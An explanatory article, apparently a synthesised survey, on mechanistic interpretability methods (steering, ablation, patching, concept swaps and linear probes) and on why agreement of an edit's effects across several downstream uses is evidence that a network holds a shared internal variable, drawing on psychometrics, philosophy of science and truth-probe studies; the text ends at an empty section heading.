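# Consistent effects across many downstream uses as evidence that an internal concept is real

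## What it means to edit a concept inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a network, both the weights it learns in training and the activations it computes anew for each input. In one common experiment, a researcher picks a concept, such as a particular country, finds a pattern in the activations that goes with it, changes the pattern and observes the output. If a language model that was about to produce "Paris" now produces "Beijing", that one changed word is only weak evidence that the pattern was the network's internal concept of the country. The researcher can test this further by making the same edit while the model answers other questions about the country, such as what its language is or which continent it is on, and checking whether those answers change to match.

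*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable in different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Most experiments start with a human word and search the network for something that corresponds to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse engineering, which takes the network apart first and then works out what each part does. The risk of starting with a human word is that the network may do the task some other way. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

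### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

h(new) = h(old) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head brings information from other positions in the text to the current one. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time and often supplies stored facts. Since each component only adds to the stream, the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This makes editing practical, because a change to the vector at one layer becomes part of the input to every later layer.

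After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. This matrix is the model's output head, the part that turns the final state into an answer. The term is unrelated to "attention head", which refers to one of many internal parts in each layer. A network can have several output heads on one shared state. For example, a game-playing network can have one that picks a move and another that estimates the chance of winning.

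*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how each attention head and each MLP neuron reads from and writes to particular subspaces of the stream through its own fixed linear maps. An edit changes the vector that every later component receives, but a component whose maps don't read the edited part computes the same output as it would have without the edit.

### Concepts as directions

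Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, the simplest place to look, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers have since turned to directions in activation space, which are fixed combinations of many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the length of the activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. The weak version has a good deal of support, but Barez and colleagues cite features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several subspaces as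 evidence against the strong one.

In a toy network, the residual stream holds two numbers. The first measures how strongly the text concerns France, and the second, China. After a sentence about France, the state is h = (2, 1). Three later components each select the country with the larger number. One outputs its capital, another its main language and the third its continent, so the network produces Paris, French and Europe.

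Real networks appear to hold many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, in which case the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions, where changing one inevitably affects the others. If the toy network also had to represent Japan in its plane, with the three countries' directions 120 degrees apart, adding 3 units of China would lower the readings for France and Japan by 1.5 each.

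### Reading and editing the state

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. In its linear form it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and g turns the result into a prediction. In the toy network a probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first; it gets 1, a positive number, and reports France. The probe sits outside the network and changes nothing in it. Its accuracy can also flatter the activations, because a powerful enough classifier can fit accidental patterns. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019: train the same probe on random labels, and credit the activations only with the accuracy above that baseline.

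Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations:

h ← h + αv

A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on texts that lack the wanted property from the average on texts that show it. Adding 3 along the toy network's China axis gives (2, 4), and the answers become Beijing, Mandarin and Asia. Any strength above 1 would give the same answers, while a strength of 0.5 gives (2, 1.5) and leaves all the answers as those for France. Real models respond less neatly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports roughly linear effects at strengths between −1 and 1, which taper off as the strength grows.

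Ablation removes something. The crudest form overwrites activations with zeros. A finer one, which *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses, resets only the component along one direction u, of length 1, to a reference value m:

h ← h − ((h·u) − m)u

The choice of m can change the result. With m = 0, ablating France in the toy network gives (0, 1), and all three answers become Chinese, although the edit added nothing about China. With m = 1.5, which might be the average France reading over ordinary text, the state becomes (1.5, 1) and no answer changes. In a real model, a null result can also mislead because of backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe these heads as idle until an ablation disables the attention head that normally performs the task, at which point they compensate for much of the lost effect.

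Patching replaces activations on one input with activations h′ that the researcher recorded on another:

h ← h′

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of patching, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can locate. Patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum locates where the model keeps track of the language. Patching between two unfinished sentences about the Colosseum, one that calls for its city and one that calls for its country, keeps the landmark fixed and locates what determines which fact the model recalls about it. Patching is also called interchange intervention, particularly when researchers compare the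 result with the prediction of an explicit causal model.

A swap is narrower still. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest of the vector untouched. In the form used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the formula is

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

Here the columns of V are the two concept directions. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the amount of each direction in the state, even when the two are not at right angles, and σ swaps the two amounts. For the toy network, c is (2, 1), σ(c) is (1, 2), and the new state is (1, 2). The answers are again Beijing, Mandarin and Asia.

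A narrow edit makes it easier to identify what changed an answer. If the toy state had a third number, 5, recording that the text is in English, the swap would turn (2, 1, 5) into (1, 2, 5) and leave the language unchanged. Patching in the whole state from a Chinese text about China might give (1, 4, 0). If an answer then changed, the researcher could not tell whether the country or the language of the text was responsible.

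Swapping and steering had the same effect on the toy network's answers for capital, language and continent, but they leave the network in different states. Suppose a fourth component detects whether the text is about France, and outputs "yes" whenever the first coordinate is above 1.5. After the swap, that coordinate is 1, so the component outputs "no". After steering, it is still 2, so the component outputs "yes" even though the other three still give the answers for China. A test of only those three would have made the two edits look equivalent.

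### What counts as a use

The toy network's capital, language and continent components are three uses of one concept. A use is any task, question, output head or internal component whose result depends on the concept. This covers both senses of "use" that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In one sense, a system uses an internal state when the state influences its outward behaviour. In the other, the state need only influence other subsystems, as when an animal holds in working memory something it never has occasion to act on.

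Each use of the concept gives a separate prediction. If the edit has replaced France with China, the capital component should produce "Beijing" and the continent component should produce "Asia". If the model answered "Beijing" when asked for the continent, that would be evidence that the edit had not replaced the concept.

### Three things "the concept is real" can mean

Researchers who say they have found a concept inside a network may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the next.

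The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that one can recover it from the activations. A successful probe establishes only this. Suppose the toy state also contained a spare copy of its two numbers that no component took as input. A probe on the copy would find France every time, but swapping the copy would change nothing. Something like this happens in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. It also cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

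To support the stronger claim that some behaviour depends on the concept, a researcher has to intervene, by steering, ablation, patching or a swap, and see the behaviour change. Baker and colleagues describe a precedent from neuroscience, in which experimenters altered activity in a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain and so influenced the animal's judgement of which way a field of dots was moving. Even when an intervention changes behaviour, the role of the altered part can remain unclear. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so researchers cannot infer from its effect what the region itself contributes.

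The strongest claim is that the network uses one shared variable, a single internal quantity, for several purposes rather than keeping a separate copy for each. A second toy network could have the state (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1), in which the capital component reads the first pair of numbers, the language component the second and the continent component the third. France is readable in this network, and behaviour depends on it. But replacing the first pair with the values for China changes only the capital, giving Beijing, French and Europe. A researcher who found that pair and tested it only with questions about capitals would get the same results from both networks.

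Some philosophical accounts of representation leave this difference out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property relative to a task. The first two require that the pattern carry information about the property and that the system use that information to perform the task; the third concerns misrepresentation. The paper objects that including the task in the definition makes statements about representation less general, and the two toy networks support this objection. The network with private copies meets the first two criteria for capitals, languages and continents, but applying them to each task separately does not reveal that the network has no shared variable.

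The difference matters in practice because researchers could predict how an edit would affect the answers to untested questions if those questions draw on a shared variable, but not if each uses a private copy. Claims of shared variables now appear regularly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a real counterpart of the toy example, in which the same swap of France for China was applied to prompts about capital, language and continent. In its summary of that work, Anthropic writes that once "France" is active inside Claude, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take images as well as text. When the picture and the concept stayed fixed and only the question varied, the same concept directions influenced the answers to different questions.

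The claim at issue is that the different uses share one variable. When one edit changes several uses, each to the answer the concept predicts, is that better evidence for the claim than a change in only one use, and if so, how much better? Agreement across uses cannot prove the claim by itself, because an edit that happened to swap all three pairs in the second toy network would also produce Beijing, Mandarin and Asia.

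## Why agreement across uses counts as evidence, and what can imitate it

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They could observe people's test scores but not a trait such as honesty, so they needed a way to decide whether several scores measured the same trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set two requirements. Different methods of measuring the same trait must agree (convergent validity), and they must agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

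Two scores may agree only because they come from the same method, so checking what they measure takes several traits and several methods. Campbell and Fiske give an example from research on attitudes to authority. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers correlated at 0.64 with their attitudes to their bosses, which on its own would suggest a single underlying attitude to authority. But attitudes to fathers correlated just as strongly, at 0.65, with attitudes to peers. When researchers measured attitudes to bosses with a checklist of descriptive traits instead, the correlation with the interview measure for fathers was only 0.19. Much of the agreement evidently came from the interview itself.

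Both requirements carry over to edits. An edit that replaces France with China should change the answers that depend on the country and leave others unchanged, such as the sum of two numbers. Some benchmarks score the two requirements separately, as cause and isolation. Like a shared method, anything the tests have in common besides the concept can make their results agree, such as a prompt template, an answer format or the texts from which the researcher computed the edit. If every question calls for "yes" or "no", an edit that merely favours "yes" will push all the answers the same way.

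Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, found the same reasoning throughout science and called it robustness analysis. A researcher detects or derives something in several independent ways, looks for what stays the same across them, works out when it does, and explains the failures. Each additional independent derivation makes it less likely that all of them are faulty. If each of m independent derivations of a result has probability p of being faulty, the probability that all of them are faulty is p to the power m. For example, if four derivations each have a 30% chance of being faulty, the chance that all four are faulty is less than 1%.

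That calculation assumes independence. Wimsatt describes twelve models that were not independent and agreed more because of their shared assumptions than because of the biology. They were mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups rather than individuals. Nearly all such models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but Michael Wade found a strong effect when he tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He then re-examined twelve of the models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the models against group selection. Every model made at least three of the five, even though some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection.

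Philosophers disagree about what makes two tests different enough to count separately. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian accounts typically appeal to probabilistic independence. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, finds the existing formal definitions unsatisfactory and argues instead that a further test adds evidence to the extent that it can rule out a rival explanation the earlier tests had not ruled out. Harris explores the limits of this account for agreement among theoretical models, but it suits edits well because they are experiments. After an edit has produced "Beijing", a second question about the capital adds little, but a question about the continent adds more because an edit that merely favours the word "Beijing" would fail it.

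Wimsatt also treats robustness as a criterion for what is real. According to Soler's introduction to a collection on robustness in science, Mieke Boon objects that agreement between methods shows that a result is reliable, but not that it is true. For a shared variable, reliability is much of what matters in practice, because the aim is to predict effects on untested uses.

### Criteria for representation and belief

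Some philosophers of mind treat wide use as part of what makes something a belief. Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a new conclusion, whereas some information in the mind is used by only one process. For example, a speaker's language system may store a grammatical rule and apply it in every conversation. Suppose the speaker also believes that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not available for general reasoning. On Stich's account the stored rule is not a belief, but it is still real and affects behaviour.

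Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation into tests. The first is met if a probe can read the property from activations it was not trained on. For the second, the researcher edits the activations to remove information about the property, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at the task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the edit to work against every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them:

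H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every such probe g

Here h is the activation vector, a is the edit and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's prediction is. The third criterion requires that the state could in principle misrepresent the input, which lets a representation explain errors. In a hypothetical example from Harding, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

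These tests apply to one task at a time. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more, because their subject is whether a language model has anything like beliefs. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the truth values that a researcher decodes from the model should mostly be right on matters where one would expect the model to know the answer.
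- **Coherence:** the decoded values should be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding should work in different domains, for cities as well as for the sizes of numbers. If the direction for "true" flipped between the two, that would count as a different code.
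- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation in working out what to output, in a role appropriate to belief.

Their main reason for uniformity is that it allows prediction. Researchers can check a decoder only on claims whose truth they already know, but they usually want the model's view on claims whose truth they don't know. A uniform representation would justify using the decoder on those claims. A second reason is that someone looking for a single belief representation should expect it to have one form.

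Uniformity concerns whether a network encodes different contents in the same way. This differs slightly from agreement across uses, which concerns whether different components use the same content. A network could have one truth direction for statements about cities, numbers and plants, yet use it only when a prompt includes the question "true or false?". It would score high on uniformity but fail a test of whether editing a belief changes advice that should depend on it.

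One objection to both requirements is that a concept may be real but local, like the rule in Stich's example. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way, and that it would then in some sense have beliefs, though no single representation of them. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to the people studying it, and that better methods could make easier to meet. So an edit that changes only one use is evidence against a shared variable but not against a local one. The toy network with private copies, for example, still uses the first pair of numbers to name capitals.

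### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly agreement counts as evidence. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that several uses share the variable under test. If they do, each use has a 0.7 probability of following the edit, meaning that its answer changes as the concept predicts. This probability is below 1 because an edit may be too weak, or a backup head may restore the old answer. If the uses share no such variable, each still has a 0.3 probability of following the edit for some other reason.

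The odds of a shared variable start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, each independent success multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each failure divides them by the same factor.

| Result | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of a shared variable |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four successes that duplicate one another | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| Three independent successes and one failure | 5.44 | 0.58 |
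| Four independent successes | 29.6 | 0.88 |

Some uses might be duplicates, such as four phrasings of one question that the model answers through the same component. If they always succeed or fail together, four successes are no more evidence than one. Most real sets of uses probably fall between full independence and full duplication, so a researcher who counts every successful prompt separately will overstate the evidence.

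The result also depends heavily on the 0.3 probability that rival explanations would produce a success. If that figure is 0.6 instead, four independent successes raise the probability that the concept is real only to 0.32, less than one success did at 0.3. A researcher therefore learns more from one use where rival explanations would probably not produce a success than from several where they probably would.

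### Several edits and several uses

A researcher can get a sharper test by applying several edits to the same set of uses. Write E(j,k) for the effect of edit j on use k, measured for example as the change in the log-odds of one answer over another. Suppose the uses all read one scalar variable, meaning a single number, such as how favourable a film review is. Edit j moves that number by an amount a(j), and use k responds to each unit of movement by an amount b(k). The effects then factor:

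E(j,k) = a(j) b(k)

The table gives invented effects for two networks.

| | Network A, use 1 | Network A, use 2 | Network B, use 1 | Network B, use 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Edit 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Network A fits the formula, with a = (0.6, 0.4) and b = (1, 0.5), so we can calculate any one of its effects from the other three. For example, 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.2. In network B, the same calculation predicts about 0.004, but the observed effect is 0.5. Each edit in network B acts almost entirely on one use, as it would if the two uses read different variables.

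Varying the strength of a single edit cannot replace the second edit. For a small vector v, the effect on use k is approximately g(k)·v, where the gradient g(k) lists how much the use changes per unit change in each activation. At strength α the effect is α(g(k)·v), which has the form a times b, with α as a, whatever the network is doing inside. Suppose a network has two private copies of a concept, and a vector moves the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.3. If each use responds one for one to its own copy, the effects are 0.6 and 0.3 at full strength and 0.3 and 0.15 at half strength. These effects factor perfectly even though the two uses rely on separate copies. The proportions may change at high strengths, but this can happen just because one use saturates before the other.

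Edits in different directions avoid the problem. The effect of edit j on use k is then g(k)·v(j). If every use depends on the state only through its component along one direction w, each gradient is a multiple of w, so g(k) = b(k)w and the effect is b(k)(w·v(j)), where w·v(j) is the a(j) of the earlier formula. If the uses depend on different directions, some pairs of edits will have effects that don't fit this product form, but the researcher has to find such a pair. Two steering vectors computed from nearly the same texts may be almost parallel, and testing both is then little better than testing one at two strengths.

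A shared variable can also fail the test. A concept such as a country takes more than one number to describe, and if it takes d numbers, the table is a sum of up to d products of the form a(j)b(k). To detect that pattern, a researcher needs more than d edits and more than d uses. Large edits can break the pattern even when the concept is a single number, because the formula is exact only when the uses respond linearly. Measured effects also always contain noise, so the researcher should compare any departure from the pattern with how much the effects vary when the experiment is repeated on fresh prompts.

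### Rival explanations and their controls

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot separate. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. At least four explanations other than a shared variable can produce agreement across uses, and each needs a different test to distinguish it from a shared variable.

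The simplest rival explanation is a direct output push, in which the edit makes certain words more likely without changing any concept. Whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream also reaches the unembedding matrix, so a vector aligned with the output direction for "Beijing" raises that word's score even if no component in between responds to the vector. The same words then become more likely whatever the question. One control is to ask questions that each call for a different word after the edit. Another is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the answer words' output directions and repeat the test. A third is to add the vector after the last layer, where no layers remain to process it. If this still produces the whole effect, the effect did not depend on later layers using a concept.

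The edit may instead supply the answer directly. If a researcher patches in activations from a point where the model had already worked out China's capital, they may contain "Beijing", and the edited run only has to output it. The edit would then give the right answer to the question used to make it, but "Beijing" or nothing useful for the others. A vector averaged over prompts about capitals, languages and continents is harder to judge because it could contain all three answers. Researchers can make this less likely by recording activations from a text that mentions China in passing, at a layer before the model has recalled facts about it. A stricter control defines the answer only in the edited prompt. For example, the prompt could say that in a certain game France is worth 7 points and China 4, then ask for the score of the country in the preceding sentence. Activations recorded on another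 text could not contain that 4 as the answer, so the model has to combine the new country with the rule in the prompt.

A multi-variable edit, such as one that swaps all three private copies in the toy network, is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it can give the correct answer on every use. Joshi and colleagues describe how such an edit can arise. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes will not separate them. Texts about China likewise differ from texts about France in everything the network stores about the two countries, so an edit based on the difference between their activations may change many variables at once.

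Testing more uses of the same kind does not rule out this rival explanation. In the earlier calculation, suppose that 0.1 of the 0.8 probability against a shared variable belongs to the hypothesis that the edit changes several variables, and that each use succeeds with probability 0.7 under either hypothesis. After four independent successes, the probability of a shared variable is then 0.62 rather than 0.88. More successes cannot raise it above two thirds, because the two hypotheses started at 0.2 and 0.1 and every success supports both equally.

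To tell whether the uses share one variable or depend on separate ones, the researcher has to try to change one use without changing the others. That means computing edits from different contrasts, dividing a successful edit into smaller pieces, and checking whether any piece changes the capital without changing the continent. If one does, the uses depend on at least partly separate variables. If none does after a serious search, and the effects of the different edits factor, a shared variable becomes more likely.

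Agreement across uses is weak evidence of how the network organises a concept when researchers edit only the earliest layers. Replacing "France" with "China" in the prompt changes every answer, and editing that word's starting vector has much the same effect, even in a network that makes a separate copy of the concept for each use one layer later. If the answers still change together when researchers edit a later layer, after the model has combined information from several words, the network has kept the variable shared at least up to that layer.

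The remaining rival explanation is general disruption, in which the edit damages the computation and performance falls everywhere. This is a particular danger for tests that count any loss of performance as a success, as ablation tests often do. Harding discusses the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", for which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT relies on whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verb forms about equally likely. But the same activations also carry information about the sentence's structure, and an edit that damaged this information could weaken the preference for "waves" by leaving BERT unable to tell which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires the edit to leave the vector otherwise unchanged.

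Researchers can check whether a second probe can still recover the sentence structure after the edit, and whether the model still performs unrelated tasks. They can also run an equal-norm control, which applies a change of the same size in a random direction. If random directions do as much harm as the chosen one, the harm is not evidence about the concept. This control does not rule out the other rival explanations. For example, a vector that directly promotes the output "Beijing" will also outperform a random one.

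### Specific answers and common shifts

Most of these controls work better when different uses call for different answers. Suppose an edit meant to represent approval makes a model rate a film higher, recommend a restaurant and agree with a political statement. All three changes could come from a general tendency to produce positive words or to say "yes". Reversing some of the questions would help distinguish these explanations. If the edit represents approval, the model's answer to "Should I avoid this restaurant?" should shift towards "no", but if the edit creates a bias towards "yes", the answer should shift towards "yes". Adding a hotel and a book to the original tests would not help, because the same general tendency predicts those results too.

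Use-specific predictions build this kind of reversal into every question. After a swap from France to China, the questions about capital, language and continent each have a different right answer. General disruption might stop the model from saying "Paris", but it is unlikely to produce "Beijing" in particular, because there are many other wrong capitals. As an invented example, suppose that without a shared variable the exact predicted answer appears with probability 0.05 rather than 0.3. Two independent successes then raise the probability of a shared variable from 0.2 to 0.98, whereas at the 0.3 rate they raise it to only 0.58. The higher figure holds only if the researcher has already dealt with carried answers and multi-variable edits, since both can produce exact answers.

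Herrmann and Levinstein's examples for their use criterion show how this could work for a belief. In one, someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection. That is a sensible answer for someone who has lost one belief and kept the rest. The apple would also be a worse answer than the umbrella, but recommending it would suggest that the edit had damaged the model's reasoning. In their second example, the researcher edits the belief that 75 is bigger than 50, and the model then recommends a $75 record player over a $50 one as the cheaper of the two.

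Such predictions are harder to make for beliefs than for grammar. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, if a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should shift from "are" to "is". But what a model should do with a changed belief depends on its goals and on what else it represents. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. A researcher who cannot state the expected answer in advance can only count changes, which almost any edit produces.

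### Claims that go further than the evidence

Published claims often don't rule out these alternatives. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung is association, such as a probe's accuracy. The second is intervention, which covers the average effect of an edit over a set of prompts. The third is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened on this particular input had one thing been different. They compared the rung each claim's method reached with the rung its wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, these claims used the word "encodes" for patching results, presented such results as "the" circuit for a behaviour, or stated findings from one dataset as general.

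That figure does not mean half of the findings are wrong. Few papers say exactly which causal quantity they estimate, so Joshi and colleagues had to infer the strength of each claim from its verbs, and some of those verbs may only reflect habit in the field. They describe the gaps as potential and attribute them to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results.

They apply the same analysis to steering. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests lets a researcher control refusal, but this does not show that the model normally uses a refusal variable. The vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not use on its own. They would accept, as evidence for a stable, reusable variable, transfer to other kinds of data, effects confined to a limited part of the activations, and interventions that combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.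 Tests across several uses bear most directly on the first and the last. Such tests do not show that the variable is necessary, because another pathway might produce the same behaviour without it.

Researchers may still mislabel a variable that passes all these tests. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that coincide with truth on almost any dataset a researcher could build, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. If a network had a shared variable for what most Westerners believe, editing it could change advice, explanations and true-or-false answers together, just as editing a truth variable would. Adding more uses would not expose the mistake. The researcher would need statements on which the two properties differ, such as true statements that most Westerners reject. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann had only to add negated sentences to show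 that one set of probes did not track truth, but they expect the other coincidences to be harder to remove.

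## Probes trained on one task and tested on others

Researchers can look for a shared variable without editing anything by training a probe on one task and applying it unchanged to activations from another. If the probe still works, the network may encode the concept along the same direction in both tasks, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires. Researchers have most often run this test on truth, meaning either whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer is correct.

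*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the geometry for a simple case, a network that represents red and blue squares and circles. Let u(red) be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and define u(blue) in the same way. A probe trained on red shapes reads along u(red). When it reads blue shapes, the gap between its average scores for squares and for circles is

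gap = |u(blue)| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At a cosine of 1 the probe transfers fully. At 0 it gives blue squares and blue circles the same average score, and at a negative cosine it tends to mistake one for the other.

Researchers often measure transfer by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the false items higher.

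### Negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about five subjects, such as animals and companies, and found that the probes could classify statements about a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81–83% on the original scientific facts and 37–41% on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. They then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

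Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure by two directions that both carry information about truth. One follows the truth of the sentence as written. The other has the opposite relation to truth in negated sentences, so in effect it follows the sentence with "not" taken out. Write t = +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let b be the same for the sentence without its "not". "Paris is not in France" has t = −1 and b = +1. A probe that puts weight x on t and y on b gives

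affirmative sentence (b = t): score = (x + y)t
negated sentence (b = −t): score = (x − y)t

Training only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish x from y, because only their sum affects the score. If the probe happens to put more weight on b, it will classify negated sentences backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences removes the ambiguity.

According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on this idea reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. On lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used another method and found a matching structure in Llama-2, with three orthogonal directions for the truth of the sentence, the truth of the sentence without its negation, and the presence of the negation. These results are good evidence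 for a direction that still tracks truth when sentences are negated, but weaker evidence that this direction is a basic variable of the network. A co-author of *Truth is Universal* conceded, in reply to a reader, that it could be a combination of other features.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, these probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. The two were about equal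 at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

Early layers cannot fully explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their older model and nonlinear probes may account for some of the difference.

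### Correctness across seven tasks

The most thorough negative result concerns answers that models generate themselves. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used seven question sets: NQ and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and another language model marked each answer against a reference. The researchers then trained a logistic regression probe for each task to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the answer.

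Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA. Performance dropped substantially between most other pairs of tasks, and transfer was especially poor for biology and mathematics. For Qwen, most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5, but the similarity between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better, but the correlation was only 0.59, so cosine similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

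Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. These performed as well as the ordinary probes, and for most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the dimensions they used overlapped. The low overlap is weaker evidence that the probes use different information than it seems, because two sparse probes can get much the same information from different dimensions. When several dimensions carry the same information, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one and drop the rest.

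Two further experiments are harder to dismiss. In one, the researchers trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and performance fell substantially whichever task they held out. In the other, they tried to rebuild the seventh task's direction from the six other probes:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They chose the six coefficients using labelled examples from the target task, which gave the combination an advantage, but it still did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. A more elaborate classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gate to choose among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

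So the best direction for one task does not lie in the space that the other six probes span. That rules out the simplest hypothesis, that every task has the same correctness direction and nothing else is informative. But the tasks could still share a common component while each also has cues of its own. A probe trained on the target task can use both, so it would outperform a probe limited to the common component even if that component were real.

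### Low cosines with some transfer

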